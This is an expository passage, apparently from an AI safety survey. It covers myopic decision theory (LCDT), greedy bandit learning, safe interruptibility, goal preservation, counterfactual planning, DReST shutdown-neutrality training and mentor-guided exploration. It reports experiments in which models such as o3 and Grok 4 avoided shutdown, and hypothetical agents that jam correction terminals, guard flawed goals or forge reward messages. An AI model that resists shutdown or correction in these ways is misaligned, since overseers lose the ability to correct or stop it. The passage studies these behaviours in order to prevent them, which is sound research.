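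Training might also bypass the restriction by accident. It rewards good results, and an inaccurate diagram can produce better results than an accurate one if its errors offset the cuts. Suppose the agent wrongly comes to believe that the first try of any new option gives a bonus of 0.2. It will value the unknown option at 0.6, try it in the first round, and match the planner's score of 6.7. Training would reinforce this false belief because it raises the score. The belief is harmless here, but the mentee feared that similar errors could make up for the agent's missing interest in influencing people, which would make deception possible again. The suggested remedy was to check the diagram's accuracy or reward accuracy directly. It was also unclear how developers could ensure that the model kept following LCDT through every adjustment.

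### Priors and longer plans

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem about the prior, the agent's fixed guess about its own actions. If its designers have it assume that it will do nothing after the present moment, it will never start a plan with several steps. Byrnes was concerned that it also would not think a problem through or gather background knowledge, since good reasoning usually takes many steps. If they instead have it assume that it will go on choosing much as it does now, it can start a long plan and count on its later self to finish. That brings back the long-term planning that myopia was supposed to rule out.

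Shimi agreed that this was a fair concern for an LCDT agent that has to solve problems directly, and he did not know where the prior should come from. He again proposed imitation, arguing that an agent that simulates HCH can think things through by working out how HCH would.

The second prior is less useful than it looks because it restores long projects but not deliberate learning. A factory's foundations are valuable if the later self was going to build there anyway, but a note recording an experiment's result is valuable only if the later self acts differently after reading it, and the cut removes that difference under any prior. An agent with the second prior might spend years building a factory without ever testing whether the machines work, unless the test had some other benefit.

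A commenter on the follow-up essay thought that LCDT would impair planning in general. An ordinary causal agent carries out a multi-step plan by treating the early steps as influences on its later self. If LCDT removes self-influence to prevent self-modification, it also removes such plans, and the commenter thought an agent without them would be fairly useless. This objection is slightly too strong, because some plans survive in the factory example if the prior is right. The commenter suggested giving the agent a very rich set of actions as one possible solution.

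In the ten-round game, that would mean the agent makes a single decision by choosing a plan for all ten rounds, such as "try the unknown option, keep it if it pays, otherwise go back". The diagram then contains no later decisions by the agent for LCDT to cut off, so the agent gives this plan its true value of 6.7 and picks it. Comparing every plan could take a lot of computation. If every round has two options and two possible results, a ten-round plan has to cover 1,023 situations, and the number of possible plans has more than 300 digits. A planner normally avoids listing them all by working backwards from the last round and calculating how each later choice should depend on what came before. An agent using LCDT can't take that dependence into account when it makes the choices one at a time.

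Treating more of the agent's behaviour as a single decision also restores its foresight. An agent that can accept a loss now for a gain nine rounds later can run an experiment, but it can also behave well until an automatic alarm is no longer active. LCDT would still cut the arrows to other people's decisions, so lying to a person would still look pointless to the agent. But the agent can bide its time for as long as its plan lasts, whereas Shimi and Hubinger wanted one that does the obvious best thing at once "instead of biding its time". How much it can foresee depends on how someone divides its behaviour into decisions. The agent earns 5 when its behaviour is drawn as ten decisions and 6.7 when it is drawn as one.

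### Learners that never experiment

In games like this one, an LCDT agent that makes one choice at a time is a greedy algorithm, which means it always takes the option that looks best on the evidence so far. Mathematicians have studied greedy algorithms for decades in "bandit" problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. They measure the learner's regret, which is how much more total payoff it would have received by always choosing the best option. Their results show when a learner needs to experiment on purpose.

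A shop that always charges the price it believes is best may never learn that it is wrong. Suppose it would sell 10 − p boxes a day at a price of £p, so the best price is £5, which brings in £25 a day. The owner wrongly believes that sales are 12 − 1.5p, and so charges £4 and expects to sell six boxes. The shop does sell six, taking £24 a day, and the owner sees no sign of the mistake. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call this an "uninformative price", because sales at that price alone cannot reveal the error. They report earlier proofs by den Boer and Zwart and by Keskin and Zeevi that a greedy seller has a nonzero chance of settling on a wrong price.

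Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when greedy learning succeeds and fails for any problem with a finite list of possible payoff patterns. They begin with a well-known failure in which each of two options pays either 1 or 0, and the learner starts with one sample of each. If the better option gives 0 and the worse one gives 1, the learner never returns to the better option, because its average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. For example, with success rates of 80% and 60%, this happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases, and the learner then loses an average of 0.2 a round forever.

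Slivkins and his co-authors call the general form of this trap a decoy. A decoy is a false account of the payoffs under which an inferior option would be best, but which gives that option its true average payoff. Experience with the option therefore fits the false account as well as the true one. Suppose the unknown option in the ten-round game is good. The belief that it is worthless is then a decoy, because the known option yields 0.5 either way, so no amount of experience with the known option can correct the belief.

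A problem without decoys is "self-identifiable": learning the true average of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. For example, if a learner knows that two options' averages add up to 1, and the one it keeps using averages 0.4, it can work out that the other averages 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues proved that in self-identifiable problems a greedy learner's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of time, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy, and the learner starts with one noisy sample of each option, it has some probability p > 0 of choosing the decoy option in every later round. After t rounds beyond the starting samples, its expected regret is at least

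$$t \times p \times \Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in average payoff between the best option and the decoy option. The probability p may be very small, but it doesn't shrink with time, so the expected loss keeps growing at a steady rate.

Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning, in which the agent never experiments, fails in almost all cases of several standard kinds of bandit problem, including those where payoffs are a linear function of an option's features. It succeeds only on problems so easy that any reasonable algorithm would succeed. Their theorem also extends to learners that choose a whole policy in each round and then see how it went. So an LCDT agent that makes one large decision every morning might plan each day well, yet still be greedy from one day to the next and keep a second-best daily plan forever.

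A varied environment can do the experimenting for the agent. Bastani and colleagues studied a learner that sees some facts about each case before choosing, as a doctor sees a patient's records before choosing a treatment. A greedy doctor gives each patient whichever treatment looks best for that patient. If patients differ enough, each treatment will look best for some of them, and the doctor will collect evidence on both without ever giving a treatment that seemed worse. Their condition, "covariate diversity", is that for some fixed λ₀ > 0 and every vector u,

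$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0$$

Here X is the list of facts about a patient, and λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, measures how much X varies in the direction where it varies least. The condition means that if a straight line divides the patients into two groups, the patients in each group still vary in every respect. They proved that under this condition and some standard assumptions, greedy learning achieves the best possible rate of regret when there are two treatments whose effects depend linearly on X.

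A small change to the ten-round game has the same effect. The known option now pays 0.3 in half of the rounds and 0.7 in the rest, at random, and the agent sees which before it chooses. The average is still 0.5. The LCDT agent takes the known option when it pays 0.7. The first time it pays only 0.3, the unknown option looks better at 0.4, so the agent tries it and learns whether it is good. The agent's expected total is 6.70, and no planner could do better. The tax has fallen from 1.7 to zero under the same restriction.

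Many real problems may have enough variety. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison of learning algorithms on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of other algorithms on more than 400. But their own guarantee applies only when there are two options. With more options or less variety, greedy learning succeeds with some probability and otherwise fails permanently.

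They also designed an algorithm called Greedy-First, since a developer may not know in advance which case applies. It starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to experiment only if the test fails. It achieves the best possible rate without the diversity condition and with any number of options. Developers could run an LCDT agent under a similar supervisor that sometimes overrules its choice and makes it try something else. The agent would then learn without planning to, but the supervisor would choose the experiments, and LCDT's argument against deception doesn't cover the supervisor. The supervisor would also have to avoid experiments that could end in disaster.

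### An agent that predicts its own actions

Treating one's later decisions as things to predict, rather than things to choose, does not have to prevent learning. A design called Self-AIXI does this and still learns on purpose. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable account of its surroundings and searches through all possible plans for the one with the highest expected reward. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, published in 2023, replaced the search with self-prediction. Their agent watches its own behaviour, learns to predict what it will do next, and picks the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted:

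$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Here h is the history so far, ξ is the agent's weighted mixture of possible environments, and ζ is its weighted mixture of possible policies for itself. Q is the expected reward from taking action a and then acting as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but its prediction of its later actions depends on the history, which will include the present action and its result. An LCDT agent's prediction of its later actions stays the same whatever it does now.

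That is enough to give information a value. In the original ten-round game, suppose Self-AIXI predicts that it will return to the known option if a try fails, and that it will stay with the unknown option with probability s if the try succeeds. It then values the try at 4.9 + 1.8s. Never trying is worth 5, so it tries if s is greater than 1/18. It needs only a little confidence that it will later use what it finds, and its prediction of itself improves each time it does.

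Catt and colleagues proved that the agent eventually does as well as AIXI, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\xi(h) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\big] \to 0$$

as the history grows. V* is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve by the agent's own beliefs, the other V is what Self-AIXI achieves, and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the real environment. The proof assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers, and that the agent's own policy is among those it considers for itself. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, a single unusual action must not leave it, on average, much further from the best achievable reward than its normal behaviour would. Catt and colleagues think this holds outside some exotic cases, but they have not proved it. They also left open which interesting sets of policies would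 contain the agent's own.

The theorem compares Self-AIXI with AIXI, and AIXI is not certain to find the best policy either. Any planner can leave an option untried if it starts out pessimistic enough about that option. In the ten-round game, a planner that gave the unknown option a 5% chance of being good would never test it. Nobody can run either agent in full, but Catt and colleagues built simplified versions of both and compared them in five small environments. The simplified Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

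Self-AIXI would not replace LCDT as a safety measure, because it predicts its influence on other people as well as its influence on itself. One compromise is to restore the arrows to the agent's own later decisions and cut only those to everyone else's. Joe Collman suggested something close to this in the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, but was thinking of agents that create other agents, and doubted that the idea would work. In Collman's version, each LCDT agent would have a number and would cut the arrows to every agent except LCDT agents with higher numbers. If each later self in the ten rounds had a higher number, this rule would restore the 6.7, and the agent would still ignore its influence on people.

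Letting the agent count its influence on its later decisions would also undo one of LCDT's protections. Hubinger had argued that an agent that starts making decisions by LCDT will never choose to stop, because it cannot believe that modifying itself would achieve anything. That argument would no longer hold, and the developers would need some other reason to expect the agent to leave its restriction in place.

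## Agents that do not resist interruption, shutdown or new goals

LCDT changes how an agent plans almost everything. Other safety measures are narrower and remove one unwanted motive, such as the motive to keep people away from the off switch, without interfering with the agent's learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how an operator can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

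Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Suppose carrying earns 1 a shift and sorting earns 0.8. (They use 0.6 for sorting, which leads to the same result.) The robot should go outside. But it rains half of the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and brings it in with nothing. A shift outside now earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its total reward will stay indoors, even though the operator only meant to keep it dry. A more capable robot might disable the shutdown button.

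### What an interruption teaches

Whether the robot learns this lesson depends on a small detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning from reward. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

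Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which the example ignores. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, and Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a separate policy chooses the agent's actions, such as "go back inside". Suppose the robot has learned that carrying a box from the yard is worth 1 and that going back in empty-handed is worth 0. It steps outside, rain starts, and the interruption policy sends it back. Q-learning's target for "go outside" is still 1 because the robot could have carried a box, while Sarsa's is 0 because the robot went back in. If both estimates start at 1 and move a tenth of the way to their targets, Q-learning's stays at 1 and Sarsa's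 falls to 0.9. Over many shifts, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.5, below the 0.8 for sorting, so the robot stops going out.

Q-learning's protection depends on recording the right action. If the robot recorded that it tried to carry a box and ended up indoors with nothing, Q-learning would also learn that carrying is rewarded only half the time.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run, the policy it learns performs as well without interruptions as the best policy for an agent that is never interrupted. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, while making fewer and fewer random choices.

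Frequent interruptions can break that last condition. If the operator always sent the robot in from the yard, it would never find out what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore put a ceiling on how often the agent obeys the button, and let the ceiling rise towards 100%. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

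where n is the number of visits to a situation, ε is the chance of a random action, θ is the highest allowed chance of obeying a press, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the robot ignores one press in ten after 100 visits to the yard, and one in a hundred after 10,000. The guarantee about learning therefore costs some safety, and it costs most at the start, when the robot knows least. The theorem also leaves out disasters, since it assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was.

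The cost in performance depends on the baseline. While the rain lasts, the Q-learning robot earns 0.5 a shift and the Sarsa robot earns 0.8, which looks like a tax of 0.3. But if someone builds a roof over the yard, the Q-learning robot earns 1 from the first day, while the Sarsa robot stays indoors at 0.8 until enough random trips outside have corrected its estimate. A small change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, computes the target with an action that the agent's own policy would have picked instead of the one the interruption imposed. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this version is safely interruptible too. They also proved a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though this agent is impossible to run in practice.

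They did not know whether every learning method could be repaired so easily, and singled out methods that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating values. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, say that safe interruptibility does not work with policy gradient methods, which belong to that group and are widely used to train language models. They cite an earlier experiment in which Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed interruptions while A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to resist them. They add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so an agent might still generalize wrongly from its training and resist shutdown later.

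Scheduled interruptions are a separate problem. If the operator switches the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down its box at 1:59. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do that, and Orseau and Armstrong thought this case might need a completely different solution.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

A capable agent might also change itself, for example by editing its own code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent with this ability would choose to use it. In one of their examples, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's goal with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

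Suppose the agent has ten games left and expects to win five, but would stop trying and win none after using the command. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- If it scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, the command is worth 10 and playing on is worth 5, so it uses the command.
- If it scores the future by its present goal but fails to foresee that the command will change how it plays, it expects 5 either way. It might use the command by accident, much as LCDT is indifferent to self-modification.
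- If it foresees the change and scores the future by its present goal, the command is worth 0 and playing on is worth 5, so it leaves the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless only for an agent of the last sort. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will never choose to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that every optimal policy for such an agent, not just one, in effect leaves its own behaviour unchanged.

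None of this restricts learning. Everitt and colleagues do not count the changing tables of Q-learning or Sarsa as self-modification, because the rule that maps the agent's whole history to its next action stays the same. The agent can also experiment on purpose, since it takes its later choices into account. It can rewrite its code to run faster, which a flat ban on self-modification would prevent. The alignment tax is zero when measured by the agent's present goal, because an agent that plans well would keep that goal anyway.

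But good planning also protects a bad goal. Suppose the developers decide that the chess program should teach beginners, which means letting them win. Under the program's present goal, the correction is worth 0 and playing on is worth 5, as with the bug. The calculation that stops the agent from corrupting its goal also gives it a reason to stop anyone from improving that goal. A stable goal also doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. If the goal is to receive messages that report a win, the agent can keep the goal and forge the messages, a problem that Everitt and colleagues left to a companion paper.

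### Planning as if the goal will never change

Holtman assumes that any goal people write for a powerful agent will be somewhat wrong, so he wants them to be able to improve it while the agent runs. Counterfactual planning, in which an agent chooses actions using a deliberately altered world model, is one way to allow this. In one of Holtman's designs, people can update the agent's reward function through an input terminal, but the agent plans with a model in which those updates have no effect.

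Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 a day for carrying boxes, and tomorrow its operators will use the terminal to make it sweep floors instead. It could jam the terminal today, but would lose 1 in reward for the missed work. A robot that foresees the update and judges it by its present goal expects a total of 10 over the two days if it leaves the terminal alone and 9 + 10 = 19 if it jams it, so it jams it. The counterfactual planner plans as if its goal will stay the same, so it expects 20 if it leaves the terminal alone and 19 if it jams it. It therefore leaves the terminal alone, and the next day it reads the new goal and plans again.

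The false assumption does not have to distort what the robot learns. Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. The "learning world" shows how the agent builds its model from experience, and the "planning world" shows how it chooses actions. The deliberately false assumption appears only in the planning world. Holtman uses the same approach to design an emergency stop button and an interlock that halts the agent before it can improve itself explosively.

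The weakness is that a planner with no reason to attack the terminal also has no reason to protect it. If taking the terminal apart still subtracted 1 from the robot's total but provided a component that added 2 to its work, the robot would expect 21 instead of 20 and would take the terminal apart. Thornley and colleagues make a similar objection to utility indifference, a related method that adjusts an agent's rewards until being shut down and carrying on are worth the same. Such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to keep its off switch working.

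### Training an agent to be neutral about its lifespan

Some theorems suggest that it is hard to make an ordinary agent indifferent in this way. Thorstad (2026) describes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects better results with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects better results from being shut down.

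Thornley and colleagues try to avoid the conclusions of such theorems by dropping the theorems' shared assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes. They train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It should prefer a good short run to a bad short run, for example, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

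Their training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times without being able to tell which attempt it is on. On attempt i, collecting a coin of value c earns

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here N is the number of earlier attempts with the same length as the current one, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has made two long runs. On its third attempt, a long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The rule rewards variety, but the agent cannot alternate between lengths because it doesn't know what it did before. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected reward under this rule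 chooses between the lengths with equal probability and then collects as much as possible.

In their main experiment, the agent moves around a grid for four steps. If it steps on a shutdown-delay button, it gets four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. They score the agent on two measures:

$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_l p_l\, \frac{C_l}{C_l^{*}} \qquad\qquad \text{neutrality} = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$$

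where p_l is the probability that the agent chooses length l, C_l is what it collects on average in runs of that length, and C*_l is the most it could collect. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is 1 for any agent that makes the most of the runs it chooses.

Ordinary agents, rewarded only for coins, learned to press the button nearly every time. DReST agents pressed it about half of the time and were slightly less useful, scoring 0.900 against 0.936. They needed about as many attempts to learn as ordinary agents did, so Thornley and colleagues called the "shutdownability tax" small. The method also works with rough estimates of m. When the researchers left out the division by m and varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's, neutrality stayed above 0.5.

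### From one grid to language models

A single grid shows little about how an agent behaves somewhere new. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, built from designs not used in training. They used two policy gradient methods, PPO and A2C. In the earlier experiment, agents trained with the same kind of method as A2C had learned to resist interruption. On the new grids, the DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising them. If so, the restriction improved what the agents learned, though only on the narrow measure of usefulness.

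An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the game. The model learned to always pick the best option for its chosen game length, as did a model trained with ordinary reward, but it took significantly longer. A later version of the paper replaces this experiment with one that uses everyday tasks and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For example, a model writing a policy memo can keep its default running time and score at most 7, or ask for more time and score up to 10.

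| Agent | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grid (Thornley and colleagues) | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| New grids, PPO (Cullen and colleagues) | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| New grids, A2C (Cullen and colleagues) | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
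| Llama-3.1-8B (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*) | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

The last two models are compared with the same models before DReST training, not with models given ordinary reward training on the same tasks, so these rows cannot show how much extra training the method needs.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between shorter and longer running times would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Resisting almost always uses some resources, so the agent would choose not to resist. Someone who is happy to settle a choice by tossing a coin would be foolish to pay to bias the coin, and they expect a competent agent to avoid the same mistake. They call their argument "somewhat speculative".

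The later experiments test this prediction with tasks unlike those in training. In one, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of shutdown at an early point, when the draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of shutdown later, when it would score 9. By spending some of its time on changing the odds, the model can make the late shutdown 70% likely, but the draft then scores only 3 or 8. The expected scores are

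$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6.0 \qquad\qquad 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 8 = 6.5$$

A model that maximises its expected score changes the odds of shutdown, but a neutral model doesn't, because doing so would make its draft worse no matter when shutdown came. Across 500 such tasks, DReST training lowered the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of tasks in which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. In the earlier experiment with the smaller Llama, where the model could extend its run by influencing a human overseer, the rate at which it did so fell from 91% to 47%.

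These reductions are large, but they still leave a 23% or 30% chance of interfering, so they are far from a guarantee. Llama also overgeneralized. It became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work no matter how long it ran, a loss of ability that neutrality does not require.

### The cost that the usefulness score leaves out

Thorstad argues that the real tax is high and that the definition of usefulness obscures it. In the first grid, an agent that always presses the button collects 3 per run, while one that presses it half of the time averages 2.5. Both can have perfect usefulness because each run is compared only with the best run of the same length. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. With two lengths and an even split, the neutral agent loses at most half of what it could have collected, but the absolute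 loss has no upper limit. On the policy memo, a perfectly neutral model would average 8.5 instead of 10.

Thornley and colleagues chose the definition deliberately, because an agent scored on total coins would have to prefer longer runs. They expect a deployed agent to treat the odds of shutdown as fixed and do as well as it can at each possible running time, as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change the date of their death. They do not intend it to choose at random whether to finish its work. On their account, the tax in the speech task is half a point, the difference between 6.0 and 6.5, and an agent with no influence over its running time incurs no tax. Cullen and colleagues plan to test how well neutral agents work when nobody adjusts the score for running time.

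Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. In the largest experiment on shutdown resistance that Thorstad discusses, researchers gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and that an agent with some respect for human wishes would treat an urgent request to stop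 as a good reason to stop.

The models in these tests had little at stake beyond a few unsolved problems, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it strongly preferred something its operators did not want. Thornley and colleagues designed neutrality as a second line of defence for that case. They concede that reliably training agents to be neutral might be as hard as giving them the right goals. They expect it to be easier, because how long an agent runs is simple to observe and reward, but the goals people want an AI to have are complicated and hard to specify.

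## Agents that ask for help instead of experimenting

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about interruptions assumes that an agent can always get back to where it was. Learning by trial and error depends on something similar, because an agent that tries an action to see what happens has to be able to recover if the result is bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" in which recovery is impossible. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which.

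Suppose the good action leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the bad one to a reward of 0. If the agent takes action A with probability p and action B otherwise, its expected total reward over T steps is pT if A is the good action and (1 − p)T if B is. For any p, at least one of these totals is T/2 or less. An agent that knew which action was good would get T, so no learning method can guarantee an expected loss of less than half the available reward, however long it runs.

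In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state like Hell a trap. Most theories of learning either assume that there are no traps or return the agent to the start after each attempt, as a simulator can. Kosoy points out that neither approach suits a spacecraft or a surgical operation if the simulator misses details that matter. A greedy learner won't enter a trap while exploring, but it may never find the best action.

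### Trying everything

An agent that is certain to find the best policy eventually has a worse problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent almost always ends up either destroyed or unable to do anything that could destroy it. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and two standards of success. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in all of these environments and with probability 1,

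$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

Here h_t is everything that has happened before step t, V^π is the agent's expected reward from then on, and V* is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from the same position. Both values are on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between them, averaged over the agent's lifetime so far, shrinks to zero. Suppose one button gives a reward two thirds of the time and another one third of the time. A strongly optimal agent's chance of pressing the worse button has to shrink to zero, but a weakly optimal agent could keep pressing it at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

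Both standards are lenient because they compare the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap meets both standards, since no policy could do better there.

For any event, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, the theorem shows that with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Inaccessible means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's word, incapacitated. Cohen and his co-authors compare an incapacitated agent to a patient in a mental hospital that does not allow pens. Taking away every means of self-harm also prevents a person from doing many other things. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may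 continue to have opportunities for destruction as long as these become rare enough.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has pressed a red button three times, got nothing, and will never press it again. Now suppose a second world is identical except that the fourth press brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world too, so the robot has to become optimal there as well. But because it never presses the button a fourth time, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world it falls short of the best policy forever, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. So it has to press a fourth time, and by the same argument a fifth. The argument also works for any finite sequence of actions that the agent keeps having the chance to carry out.

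If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. With unlimited presses, its chance of survival is zero.

The proof needs one assumption about the real world, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": the agent's prospects do not approach the maximum reward forever. If they did, the imaginary fourth press could lead to nothing better, and the robot could safely ignore it. But all the asymptotically optimal agents designed by then try everything even without this assumption. One of them is Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more, and it was the first agent known to meet the strong standard in all computable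 environments.

The theorem does not cover an agent that rules out some environments in advance, such as one that knows the red button can never lead to Heaven. It also gives no date, so an agent could do useful work for a very long time first. Nor does it cover agents that stop exploring, such as AIXI, the idealised planner on which Self-AIXI is based. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives nothing until some unknown step, then 1 forever. The agent starts out believing there is an even chance that the second option will never give a reward, and that an early start is likelier than a late one. Trying the second option is initially worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should explore. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the option will ever give a reward at 1 in 103. Another try is then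 worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops. It will never find out if the rewards start at step 150. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and one of them describes wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and accepting that he would never know.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal, which is to do at least as well as a mentor. A mentor is a person or a trusted system that can take over and choose the agent's actions. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs, and otherwise it hands control to the mentor and watches. The probability that it hands over is

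$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1}\; \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\, \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\, V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where V_{m,k} is how much Mentee expected, k steps ago, to learn from m steps of watching the mentor, and η is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. The fractions add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. Mentee measures learning by how far its beliefs would move, both about the environment and about how the mentor behaves.

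Cohen and colleagues proved that β shrinks to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. Both results hold because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn. It can't keep handing over to the mentor at a steady rate, because it would then have to keep learning at a steady rate. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it will switch to that policy if its own is worse.

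Mentee's exploration is safe as long as the mentor would never carry out a dangerous series of actions, even if the mentor isn't an expert and can't recognise danger. Some other designs ask a supervisor to block dangerous actions, but a supervisor might not see that an unfamiliar series of actions is dangerous. Acting as a mentor, the same person might never carry out that series, simply because it is complicated and strange. This protects only Mentee's exploration. When Mentee chooses its own actions, it may still generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while doing what it thinks is best.

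Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The other agents had no mentor, so the comparison with them mainly shows how much a little knowledge of the traps can help.

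### How often an agent has to ask

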